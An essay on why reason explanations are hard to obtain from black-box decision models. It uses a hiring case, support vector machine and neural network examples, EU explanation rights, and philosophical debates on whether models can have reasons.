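# Obstacles to giving reason explanations for black-box models

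## What a reason explanation is, and what a black-box model computes

Employers, lenders and phone companies use machine-learning models to help decide whom to interview or accept as a customer. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to past examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Many of these models are black-box models, which means that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Researchers in explainable AI try to make that process visible, or at least to give a usable account of it. One kind of account is a reason explanation, which identifies what the decider took to count in favour of a decision. People give each other reason explanations every day. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues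 (2022) argued that people who rely on black-box models often need reason explanations from these models too, and described the obstacles to providing them.

### Two senses of "reason"

Philosophers of action use the word "reason" in two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. That vegetables are healthy is a normative reason to eat them, whether or not anyone cares. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone relies on in acting because she thinks it favours the action, and it can be false. Baum and colleagues give the example of a person who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so she has no normative reason of that kind to eat it. The supposed iron content is still her motivating reason, and an explanation of why she eats spinach has to mention it.

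A reason explanation explains a decision by giving the decider's motivating reasons. It gives motivating rather than normative reasons because systems make mistakes. If an explanation listed only the good grounds for turning an applicant down, it would leave out the bad ground the system actually relied on. The explanation must therefore name information that contributed to the output, not offer a plausible story made up afterwards. It need not name all of that information, just as a person who weighed dozens of considerations may mention only the two that matter most to a colleague's question. The same applies to a model that takes in far more information than a human could, though someone then has to work out which pieces mattered most.

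As applied to software in this argument, "motivating reason" means information that plays a certain role in producing the output. The term does not imply that the system is aware of anything, and whether models can have reasons even in this sense is disputed.

A causal account is much broader, because it includes everything that brought a decision about, and much of that was never anyone's reason. The full causal history of the spinach would include the nerve impulses that moved the shopper's hand and the magazine article that gave her the false belief, but neither was her reason for choosing it. Similarly, a headache might cause a recruiter to mark an application down, but he would not be holding the headache against the applicant, and she could not usefully argue with him about it. An engineer could also write out every multiplication between a model's input and its output. The list would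 be a complete and correct causal account, but an applicant could read all of it without learning what had counted against her.

Counterfactual explanations also fall short, because they state only what change in the input would have changed the output. They can show that an applicant would have ranked higher without a certain fact, but not whether that fact counted against her or merely cancelled something in her favour. Baum and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with an applicant whose mother bribed a college to admit her.

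### Herbert and April

Their main case is a hiring decision. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. His company gives him a decision support system that ranks the applicants and recommends which ones to keep considering, but he makes the final choice. One of the applicants is April, a Black woman.

If the company had automated the whole process and the system had excluded April because of her race and gender, there might be nobody to blame, since the developers and buyers might not have been able to foresee that output. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Putting Herbert in charge of the decision means there is someone who could be blamed, but he also has to be in a position to know what he is doing. Suppose the system is biased against Black women and Herbert, who has good grounds to trust an accredited product, follows its recommendation.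 He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

An explanation would help Herbert even if the system never used race directly. If he learned that the ranking depended on April's college, hobbies and zip code, he might notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood is mostly Black, and start checking how the system rated similar candidates.

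The second version of the story is harder, because here the system may well be right. April made the top ten but not the system's top three. Herbert has read the ten applications himself and put her in his top three. She has more relevant work experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language that is useful but not essential, and experience of working abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and a contrary recommendation from a reliable system can reasonably make him doubt his judgement. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases.

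Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell whether the system is mistaken or he is. The system may have a bug or a bias against women of colour. Or it may have information that he lacks, or have detected a pattern that he missed. In the example, applicants with exactly April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs, so qualities that would each count in favour of hiring her count against it when combined. Herbert's decision would therefore be arbitrary whether he kept April in the running or dropped her. Even if he wanted the company to end up with an unsuitable manager, he would not know which to do.

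Herbert could side with whichever has been right more often in the past, himself or the system. Baum and colleagues concede that this helps where the records differ. But the records may not differ, and in hiring they are hard to establish, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Another objection is that such disagreements are rare. The reply is that they are the occasions on which the system can improve a decision, because a recommendation to do what Herbert would have done anyway changes nothing. That goes slightly too far, since agreement from an independent source can reasonably make a person surer, but it is hard to see why a company would pay for a system whose advice Herbert can use only when he already agrees with it.

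To settle the matter, Herbert needs to find out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. In a disagreement of fact, they represent the world differently. One treats a claim as true and the other does not, or they assign it different degrees of certainty. Suppose Herbert believes that April has more relevant experience than the other candidates, but the system's data show that she has less. If the explanation gives lack of experience as the reason for her low rank, he can check her CV.

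In a disagreement of relation, the two sides may agree on the facts but disagree about how they count. One side may count a fact in April's favour that the other counts against her, or give the same fact more weight. They may also differ over modifiers, which are facts that change the force of other facts: a disabler cancels a reason, an attenuator weakens it and an intensifier strengthens it. The pattern of early departures is an example of a disagreement of relation. Herbert and the system both have April's grades, languages and work history, but only the system counts the combination against her. Rereading the CV would not help Herbert resolve this. He would have to ask whether the pattern is real, and whether his company minds losing a good manager after two years.

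To be useful to Herbert, a reason explanation must therefore state which pieces of information served as reasons, which side each supported and how strongly, and which of them modified others. This is a lot to ask, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the hiring system in their story is unrealistically simple and that real ones can depend on millions of parameters. They also allow that other kinds of explanation might make Herbert responsible if he interpreted them properly, though this would take extra work.

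### Who asks for reasons

Herbert wants reasons because he oversees a system's recommendations. April may want them so that she can contest the result, and lawmakers have given people in her position some rights. US federal credit laws require lenders to explain refusals in "adverse action notices". Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn that an explanation can satisfy such laws and still do little to help people judge whether the basis of the decision was defensible, since a model they can read may rest on statistical relationships they have no intuitions about.

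The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), read this as a genuine right to an explanation. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they can understand the reasons that led to it. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, and that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. They also thought it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation and gives less than Herbert needs.

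The GDPR right is a poor fit when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits better, because it covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Its main requirement is an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Douglas, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Amendments in force since July 2026 have made it less certain when the right will apply. They postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and employment is among the fields affected (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which was also the date for Article 86, did not change (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). But the right applies only where the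 system is high-risk, so an applicant like April cannot safely count on it before December 2027.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed new wording for its article on automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop this new wording. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, so the wording that the judges interpreted was still in force.

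### What the two kinds of model compute

The black boxes at issue are support vector machines and neural networks. Both take a list of numbers as input, so somebody has to turn each CV into such a list before either can process job applications. The list contains the applicant's years of experience, their average grade, and a 1 if they speak a foreign language or a 0 if they don't. We will call a new applicant's list x.

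A support vector machine classifies x by comparing it with selected past cases:

f(x) = sign( Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b )

Each xᵢ is a case from the training data, say an earlier applicant, and yᵢ is that applicant's label, +1 for shortlisted and −1 for rejected. The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar the earlier applicant is to the new one. The weight aᵢ, which is never negative, sets how much the earlier case counts. For each past case, the model multiplies the weight, label and similarity, then adds up the products, as Σ indicates. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and "sign" keeps only whether the result is positive or negative. Training sets the weights and b by finding the boundary with the widest margin between the two labels, with some tolerance for cases on the wrong side. Cases well clear of the boundary get a weight of zero, so only the remaining cases, called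 support vectors, contribute to the sum.

Suppose that three earlier applicants remain. Two of them made the shortlist and have weights of 0.9 and 0.3; the third was unsuccessful and has a weight of 1.2. April's similarity to them is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.21. With b = 0.1 the total is −0.11, and the output is −1, a rejection. (To rank applicants, a company could use the total and leave out the sign.)

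Herbert can inspect every step of this calculation, but he learns only that April resembles someone the company once turned down. A common kernel is K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), where ‖xᵢ − x‖ is the distance between the two lists and γ, a positive number, sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. All of April's traits go into that one distance, so the sum has no separate term for her grades or her languages.

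A neural network passes its numbers through layers of simple units. One layer computes

h = g(Wx + c)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each unit. A unit multiplies every number in x by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, and adds its own constant from the list c. The function g then acts on each result separately; a common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results form a new list, h, which is the input to the next layer. Stacked layers compute h₁ = g(W₁x + c₁), then h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + c₂), and so on up to the final layer, which gives the output. Stacking is worthwhile because of g, since without it two rounds of multiplying and adding would be equivalent to a single round.

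A tiny network can reproduce the kind of pattern that Herbert missed. Let x have two entries. The first is 1 if the applicant has top grades, the second is 1 if the applicant has worked abroad, and each is otherwise 0. One unit adds the two entries. Another adds them and subtracts 1, so that after g it gives 1 for an applicant with both strengths and 0 for everyone else. The output is the first unit's result minus three times the second's. An applicant with neither strength scores 0. Having just one raises the score to 1, but having both lowers it to 2 − 3 = −1.

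The second unit in this example is easy to interpret because the weights were chosen by hand to make it so. A working network instead gets its weights from training, which usually starts with random values and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the examples. The finished tables can hold billions of unlabeled numbers.

Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks. The software splits a text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Many layers then process the lists, and some combine information from different places in the text. The last layer gives a score to every piece that could come next. The software selects one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

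Such models are "high-dimensional", meaning that it takes many numbers to describe a single case. Two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper and three as a point in a room, but nobody can draw a space with a thousand dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Even when the input is short, the spaces inside a model can have many dimensions. A layer with 4,000 units turns any input into a point in 4,000 dimensions, and the kernel given above is mathematically equivalent to a comparison in infinitely many dimensions.

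Companies often keep their models confidential, which is a separate problem. Baum and colleagues set secrecy aside and focus on models that people would not understand even if they could see every weight.

### The three obstacles

Baum and colleagues name three possible obstacles to giving reason explanations for black-box models. First, the model may have learned its task without any structured reasoning, leaving no reasoning to report. Second, there may be structured reasoning, but spread over many artificial neurons in a form that people cannot find or read. Third, people might uncover the reasoning but fail to understand it, because it is too complicated or its concepts are too unlike human ones. Baum and colleagues do not claim to know which models, if any, each obstacle affects.

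## How absence, inaccessibility and incomprehensibility of reasons differ

Reasons are absent if the model does no structured reasoning, meaning a process whose intermediate states stand for something, such as "this applicant will probably leave soon", and together lead to the output. They are inaccessible if the model does reason this way but people cannot find and read the reasoning. They are incomprehensible if people can find and read the reasoning but do not understand it.

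The question of whether people can access a network's reasoning arises only if that reasoning exists, and the question of whether they can understand it arises only if they can access it. Absence therefore rules out the other two obstacles. Inaccessibility may conceal incomprehensibility, since researchers could spend years extracting a network's reasoning and then discover that they cannot follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who write about mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand neural networks through their internal causes and effects), are optimistic about all three obstacles. They hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

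Baum and colleagues stress that a system that lacks reasons because it has no reasoning process could still be very reliable. They compare it to a person with tacit knowledge, who knows how to do something but cannot state what she knows. In a footnote, they also allow a much weaker sense of "reasoning", in which a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions given certain information. Every working model reasons in that sense, so absence is a possible obstacle only if reasoning requires something more, such as intermediate states.

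### Three hiring systems with identical outputs

Suppose Herbert's company uses an application form with 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill it in. The company is trying out three systems, called the Scorer, the Network and the Rulebook. They make the same shortlisting decision on every possible form, and all three reject April.

The Scorer is a support vector machine. It compares April's form with the forms of people the company hired in the past, and hers is closer to those of the bad hires than to those of the good ones. With the kernel described earlier, such a machine can reproduce any pattern of acceptances and rejections over a finite set of forms if it stores enough cases.

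The Network has learned three rules. Applicants with top grades, a foreign language and experience abroad are attractive to other employers. Attractive applicants who do not already live in the city will probably leave soon. Anyone who will probably leave soon, or who has too little experience, is rejected. The Network represents "will probably leave soon" in a pattern across thousands of units, which also take part in other patterns, rather than in a single unit. A large network could realistically have such simple contents. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2025 review, found many cases in which complex and opaque networks had learned simple representations.

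The Rulebook follows 40,000 explicit rules, many with exceptions that refer to other rules, and the company has printed them all. Another edition of the Rulebook has only one rule, but it uses categories that no person has. Let G be an arbitrary group of forms that matches no human concept. Let H contain the forms outside G that the other systems reject and the forms inside G that they accept. The rule "reject any form that is in exactly one of G and H" then gives the same result as the other systems for every applicant.

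Herbert wants to know why April was ruled out. The Scorer's developers can tell him only whom she resembles, because there is no further reason. The Network ruled her out because she will probably leave soon, but its developers have no access to that reason. The Rulebook's developers can give him a printout of the reasons, but he can't understand it.

Resemblance to past cases might also count as a reason. A doctor can tell a patient that earlier patients with identical symptoms had cancer, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, counts this as one of two ways to justify a diagnosis. But the doctor can also say which symptoms she means, whereas the Scorer merges all 20 answers into one distance. If it compared applicants on one trait at a time, the case for counting resemblance as a reason would be much stronger, and it would be fair to say that the Scorer did some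 structured reasoning.

Herbert could not tell the systems apart by trying out forms. If he changes April's answer to say that she already lives in the city, all three shortlist her. They agree about every other change too, so their track records and even a complete set of counterfactual explanations would be identical. Real systems seldom agree everywhere, and their differences can provide clues. A similarity score may shift gradually as more answers change, whereas a rule can reverse the result at a single point. Such clues are not conclusive, because a similarity scorer with enough stored cases can imitate a sharp rule, and a network can learn a gradual one.

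### Testing for each obstacle

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has intermediate steps. They can intervene by changing part of the model's internal state to see how the output changes. The tiny network from the previous section has a unit that gives 1 only for applicants with both top grades and experience abroad. If a researcher forces this unit to 0, these applicants' score rises from −1 to 2, which is what they would get if the combination did not count against them.

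A change in the output does not by itself show that there was a step. In the earlier example of a support vector machine, April's total was −0.11, partly because her similarity to an unsuccessful applicant was 0.6. Setting that similarity to zero raises the total to 0.61 and puts her on the shortlist. But the 0.6 reflected her distance from this person on all traits at once, so deleting it drops that person from the comparison without removing any particular consideration about April.

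Researchers should therefore say beforehand what they think a state stands for, and predict which outputs will change and which will not. In the Network, switching "will probably leave soon" from yes to no should put April on the shortlist, but should make no difference to an applicant who also has too little experience. If both predictions come true, along with many others like them, researchers can reasonably conclude that the state is a step in the Network's reasoning.

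Researchers need a candidate state before they can intervene on it. A successful intervention shows that the step exists and that they have found it, but a failed one shows only that this candidate was wrong, not that there is no step.

Researchers therefore also need a good method of searching for candidate reasoning steps, and they need to know how often it works. They can measure this by building networks around rules they chose and counting how often the method finds those rules. If the method finds steps in the model they care about, the reasoning was accessible after all. If it finds none, the model may have no such steps, or the method may have missed them.

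How strongly a failed search suggests that a network doesn't reason in steps depends on how often the method finds steps in networks that do. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a network does or does not reason in steps, and that the method never reports steps that aren't there. If the method found the steps in 95 of 100 test networks designed to use them, a failed search lowers the probability that the network reasons in steps from 50% to about 5%, because 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05. If it found them in only 20 of 100, the probability falls only to about 44%. Both figures assume that the test networks resemble the real one. They may not, since training can spread a step across units in ways that no designer would choose.

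Absence is easier to establish when people know the whole procedure. The Scorer's formula shows every kind of operation it performs, so nobody needs to search it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) contrasts decision trees, which classify cases by a chain of if-then rules, with support vector machines, which offer no such chain. Knowing the formula doesn't help much with neural networks, because the formula for a layer is the same whatever the network has learned. Anyone with access to a trained network can look up its weights, but *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls this transparency "numerically trivial", since in general people cannot work out from the weights what rules the network follows.

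The test for incomprehensibility is to give people a complete and correct description of the reasoning and see whether they can predict the outputs for new applicants. Selbst and Barocas regard this ability to run a model in one's head as a minimum requirement for understanding it. They add that the ability can be partial, since a person may know how a few inputs affect the output without being able to work out every case. The test needs a time limit, because with a few weeks and a lot of paper, Herbert could apply all 40,000 rules to April by hand without understanding the model any better.

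Herbert might also pass the test without understanding the Rulebook. If he happened to guess the Network's three rules, he could predict all of the Rulebook's outputs, even though the Rulebook follows different rules. A stricter test would be to ask him what would happen if the developers deleted a certain rule or moved April out of G. To answer, he would have to know how the Rulebook reaches its results.

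A description can fail this test even if every line is simple. Søgaard gives the example of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative by the words in them. For a short review, one can say that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As the reviews get longer, so do the lists of words, and eventually nobody can keep them in mind.

### Other ways of classifying opacity

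Many accounts of opacity start from what people do not know. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a system as opaque to someone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything that matters for knowledge about it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this definition to AI. The definition covers inaccessibility well but misses absence, because a person could know everything about the Scorer and still have no reasons to report. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) thinks the definition accounts for only part of the problem. He suggests that another cause is the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of models. This could be because researchers have not found such a description or because none exists.

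Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful. A company can end secrecy by publishing its model, and Herbert can make up for his technical illiteracy by consulting an expert, but neither step would tell him why the Network rejected April. The third form covers both inaccessibility and incomprehensibility. Burrell also describes a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people interpret meaning (quoted in Larsson et al., *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, 2022). Such a mismatch could also result from absence, but Burrell's classification does not separate a procedure whose meaning people cannot make out from one that has no such meaning.

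Selbst and Barocas adapted Burrell's scheme and added a distinction between inscrutable and nonintuitive models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot inspect or comprehend them. This definition fits the 40,000 rules exactly. It also covers much of what makes the Network hard to read, but it leaves out the absence of reasons because it assumes that the model has rules. In a footnote, Selbst and Barocas extend inscrutability to models that use features with no equivalent in human thought, such as G. They worried less about such models because, in 2018, models for decisions such as lending mostly used features that experts had chosen by hand.

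People can read and follow the rules of a nonintuitive model but cannot see why the rules should hold. Such models face none of the three obstacles. Selbst and Barocas quote a legal scholar's prediction that marketers will use the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. A reason explanation could state that rule in one sentence. The customer would then know the system's motivating reason but could still doubt that it was a good one. Herbert would be in the same position if he learned that April's strengths counted against her but did not know about the pattern of early departures.

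Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes "prediction opacity" from "learning opacity". Training-opacity concerns a model's history, so it is separate from the three obstacles. Someone could understand the Network's three rules perfectly without knowing how it learned them.

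Inference-opacity is more relevant here. Søgaard's test for what causes it is to add one property to a model that people understand and see whether they still understand it. Adding nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque, since small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow, and many people cope with tax systems that apply a different rate above a threshold. Increasing size is enough, because almost no one could follow thousands or millions of nested if-then statements. Søgaard concludes that size is the only one of the five properties he considers that is sufficient for inference-opacity.

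This is a good account of the 40,000 rules, but a model's size has little to do with whether reasons are absent. The support vector machine in the previous section had only three stored cases, yet its calculation contained no reason for rejecting April. We also can't tell from the argument about size whether a large network's reasoning is hidden, too complicated or absent.

Other authors distinguish between what people do not know and what they could never know. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases in which analysts cannot possibly know what a system might do. Wood and Rebera's *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly separates opacity in practice from opacity in principle. Wood and Rebera consider neural network-based systems opaque in both ways, citing Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying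 the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025) among other sources.

The distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle cuts across the three obstacles. Inaccessibility might last only until someone invents a better search method, or it might be permanent. Reasons can likewise be incomprehensible in practice, like a list of 40,000 rules, or in principle, as a category that no human mind could form would be. Wood and Rebera also attribute opacity in principle to layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify. This seems premature, since the failure of today's methods does not show that every method would fail.

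### Degrees and mixed cases

The obstacles also come in degrees. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that black boxes lie on a continuous spectrum of understanding. This fits inaccessibility and incomprehensibility, which depend on the observer's abilities, tools and time. An engineer may be able to follow 400 rules that would be too much for Herbert. Absence does not depend on the observer in this way, but it can be partial, because a model may go through one real intermediate step and do the rest by similarity.

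The obstacles can differ between parts of one model. A hiring network might assess experience in a way researchers can read, estimate the risk of early departure in a way they cannot, and judge hobbies by overall resemblance to past employees. It would then make sense to ask the three questions about each part separately. Since a reason explanation only needs to include the most important reasons, the readable parts may be enough for Herbert.

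They may also mislead him. Suppose the readable parts of the network add 2 points to April's score and the unreadable parts subtract 3. An explanation based on the readable parts would list only factors in April's favour, even though the system rejected her, and Herbert would notice that something was missing. If the readable parts instead subtracted 1 point, the explanation would look complete but leave out three quarters of what counted against her. When the contributions add up, researchers can guard against this by checking how much of the score the readable parts account for, even if they cannot read the rest.

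## What it would take for a model to have reasons

Suppose researchers find the state in the Network that stands for "will probably leave soon", switch it on and off, and correctly predict the outputs each time. This would show that the Network reasons in steps. Some philosophers would still deny that April's likely departure was the Network's reason for rejecting her, because they think nothing inside such a model could be a reason. They would call the state one more cause of the output, like the recruiter's headache.

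Experiments can help establish whether a model does structured reasoning, but no experiment on the Network would settle whether any state of a model could be a reason, because that is a conceptual question about what having a reason requires. A person can expect structured reasoning from machines and still deny that they have reasons. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) that explaining black-box models by their reasons is a mistake. Yet part of his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), develops a formal model of moral reasoning in which a moral reason is the premise of a default, a rule that holds unless something overrides it. Premises and defaults have numeric values, so a system can add reasons together, and it could learn the values of the defaults by the method that trains neural networks. Graff does not think such a system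 would thereby have moral reasons of its own.

The conceptual objection is not specific to black boxes. If it is sound, the printed Rulebook probably has no reasons either, since being readable does not turn a cause into a reason. Besides Baum and colleagues, the objection also affects *Justifiability and AI*, which argues that effective explanations should be able to supply motivating reasons. That is impossible if models have none.

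### Reasons as information with a role

Baum and colleagues require much less for a system to have a motivating reason. Some information only has to play a certain role in determining the system's output, and the system need not be aware of anything. They call this a functional view because it identifies reasons by what they do.

The view can separate reasons from other causes. Suppose an old file format garbles April's CV, and the system reads her 12 years of experience as 2. The file format caused her low score, but the system's motivating reason was the information that lowered the score, namely that she has two years of experience. This information can be the system's motivating reason even though it is false, just as the supposed iron was the shopper's reason for eating spinach.

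Whether a model has reasons depends largely on what the "certain role" is. In their footnote on reasoning, Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Paul Boghossian's discussion of inference and count a mere disposition to reach certain conclusions as reasoning. A table that listed a verdict for every possible form would meet this standard, so no working model would lack reasons by it. Their position is still consistent, because they call this sense of reasoning deflationary and leave open whether systems reason in any fuller sense.

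Dispositions also leave out something that Herbert needs to know. Take the applicant whose mother bribed a college to admit her. Let Y be 1 if an applicant went to Yale and B be 1 if her family paid a bribe, and let each be 0 otherwise. Compare two ways of computing a score:

Y × (1 − B)  and  max(0, Y − B)

Both formulas give 1 to an applicant who went to Yale without a bribe, and 0 in the other three cases, so the two systems have the same dispositions. In the left-hand formula the bribe is a disabler, which cancels the value of Yale but has no force of its own. In the right-hand formula it is a reason against the applicant that takes away a point, and the score cannot fall below zero. A researcher can tell the systems apart by intervening to raise the internal value for Yale from 1 to 2 while leaving the bribe in place. The left-hand formula still gives 0, but the right-hand one now gives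 1.

Whether a fact was a reason or a disabler therefore depends on how the system computes its output. The functional view is more plausible if it takes this into account. It could say that information is a motivating reason when an internal state carries it and pushes the output in one direction with a certain strength. Information that changes the strength of that push would be a modifier. This is close to what structured reasoning requires, and it again allows for systems that lack reasons, such as the table of verdicts, which has no such states. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, similarly require that an interpretation of a network reflect how its neurons interact through their weights and activation functions.

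### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian himself thought that inference took more than a disposition. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), he holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. He describes a habitually depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. However regularly this happens, the man has not inferred the second thought from the first, because he does not think that the first supports the second.

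The Network's "will probably leave soon" state leads to rejection just as regularly. One might try to distinguish the Network from the depressed man by finding a further state that represents early departure as supporting rejection, but this starts a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. The further state would only be another premise, and the Network would need yet another state to take both premises together to support rejection. The same regress arises for people, so taking cannot be an extra belief behind every step. Boghossian considered that it might be a matter of following a rule, in a sense that no one can analyse further. Critics therefore cannot fault a model merely for lacking a representation of support at every step.

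A more modest test is whether the step from premise to conclusion depends on the premise supporting the conclusion. Someone who treats early departure as a reason to reject April will stop drawing that conclusion if she learns the job lasts only six months. The depressed man would probably have his gloomy thought whatever he learned about fun and suffering. The Network does badly on this test. Its form has no question about the length of the job, and its weights no longer change, so early departure will count against applicants even when the job is too short for it to matter.

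### Graff's argument

Graff argues against the view that models have reasons, which he attributes to Baum and colleagues and the philosopher John Zerilli.

1. There are two main families of views about reason explanations, one causal or dispositional and the other interpretative.
2. On a causal or dispositional view, the decider's states must ground a normative attitude, in which the decider treats something as counting for or against the decision.
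3. It is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
4. On an interpretative view, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decider's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decider accurately, and the decider must have recognisable concerns and beliefs.
5. Black-box models, and the methods that researchers have designed to explain them, do not meet these conditions.

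Graff concludes that explainable AI does not give reason explanations on either kind of view, and that causal explanations describe its results better.

The claim about causal views is the more cautious of the two, since something unclear may still be true. Assessing it requires an account of what treating a fact as a reason involves beyond letting the fact affect the output. One plausible answer is flexibility. Herbert's belief that April will leave soon counts against giving her a permanent job, but it would count in favour of offering her a short contract or asking her to train a deputy. The Network's state can only lower a score. It is reasonable to doubt that a state with only one use is an attitude, but less so if the state has more uses.

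On interpretative views, the difficulty arises when Herbert asks a follow-up question. He asks why the Network rejected April and learns that she will probably leave soon. He then asks why that counts against her. A human recruiter would mention the cost of finding another manager. For the Network, the true answer is that the company had labelled earlier applicants who left quickly as bad hires, and training adjusted the weights to match. This explains the output but doesn't show it in a good light from the Network's perspective, and it is hard to see what that perspective would be.

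Herbert may not need the Network to answer the second question, because he can ask his own company whether early departures are costly. But Graff also warns that talk of reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much. In the example of the six-month job, if Herbert hears that the Network "had a reason" for rejecting April, he may assume that it took into account what departures cost the company. He would then trust it to treat applicants for temporary jobs differently, which it will not do.

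### Reasons by proxy

Applicants may want an answer to the second question too. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers a person whose mortgage application fails because of a short loan history. Knowing which factor made the difference may be enough for someone who wants to do better next time, but it does not show whether the decision was fair. The system may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, which would arguably be less fair. To judge this, the applicant needs the justification for using loan history, which Taylor thinks only a reason explanation can give.

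Taylor doubts that it is coherent to ask an automated system for a reason explanation. People use reason explanations to understand one another and hold one another accountable, so someone who asks for reasons treats the decider as a rational being. Taylor compares asking an automated system for reasons to the mistake of asking a cloud why it rained or blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

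The comparison between the hiring system and a falling branch goes too far. The system gives applicants different results because of information about them, which is what the company uses it for, whereas information about a car's owner plays no part in whether a branch falls on it. Taylor says that automated systems lack features such as sentience and rationality, which people usually take to be the basis for exchanging reasons. Whether sentience is necessary is disputed. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* argues that a being without consciousness could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. This does not show that any existing system can do these things, but if it is right, a system's lack of feeling is not enough to show that it cannot have reasons.

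Taylor also suggests that a system may have reasons by proxy, because its decisions may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. This works when somebody chose the rule. If managers told the developers to mark down people who change jobs often, that was the managers' reason and they can be asked to defend it. But the system found April's combination of strengths in the data, and nobody at the company had thought of it, so it was nobody's reason. The managers could say only that they used the system because they wanted to appoint a good candidate, which Herbert already knew. Taylor notes that even when a company does have reasons, it often does not disclose them. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

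### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends reason explanations without claiming that machines literally have beliefs and desires. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In Dennett's favourite example, someone who assumes that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best few. Predicting the move from the flow of electrons in the computer's circuits would be hopeless. When the intentional stance works, Zerilli thinks we may attribute to the machine whatever plays the role of beliefs and desires, without asking what beliefs ultimately are.

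His main case is a neural network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend from 80 pieces of information about them. Both this information and the generalisations that the network learned in training count as beliefs. Suppose one generalisation is that prisoners over 21 are high-risk if their offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knew this and a few similar rules could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender, whose offence is rated 7, will get a low risk score. A prisoner could also use the network's beliefs to contest a score. If the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, the prisoner would have grounds to challenge the score's legality.

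Desires are more of a problem. A chess computer tries to win, but a network like this one only reproduces the kind of response it learned, so its desire is little more than a desire to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that such desires are trivial but denies that they are useless. We could know everything a parole officer believes about reoffending and still predict his decision wrongly if we didn't know that he stood to gain from a prisoner's release.

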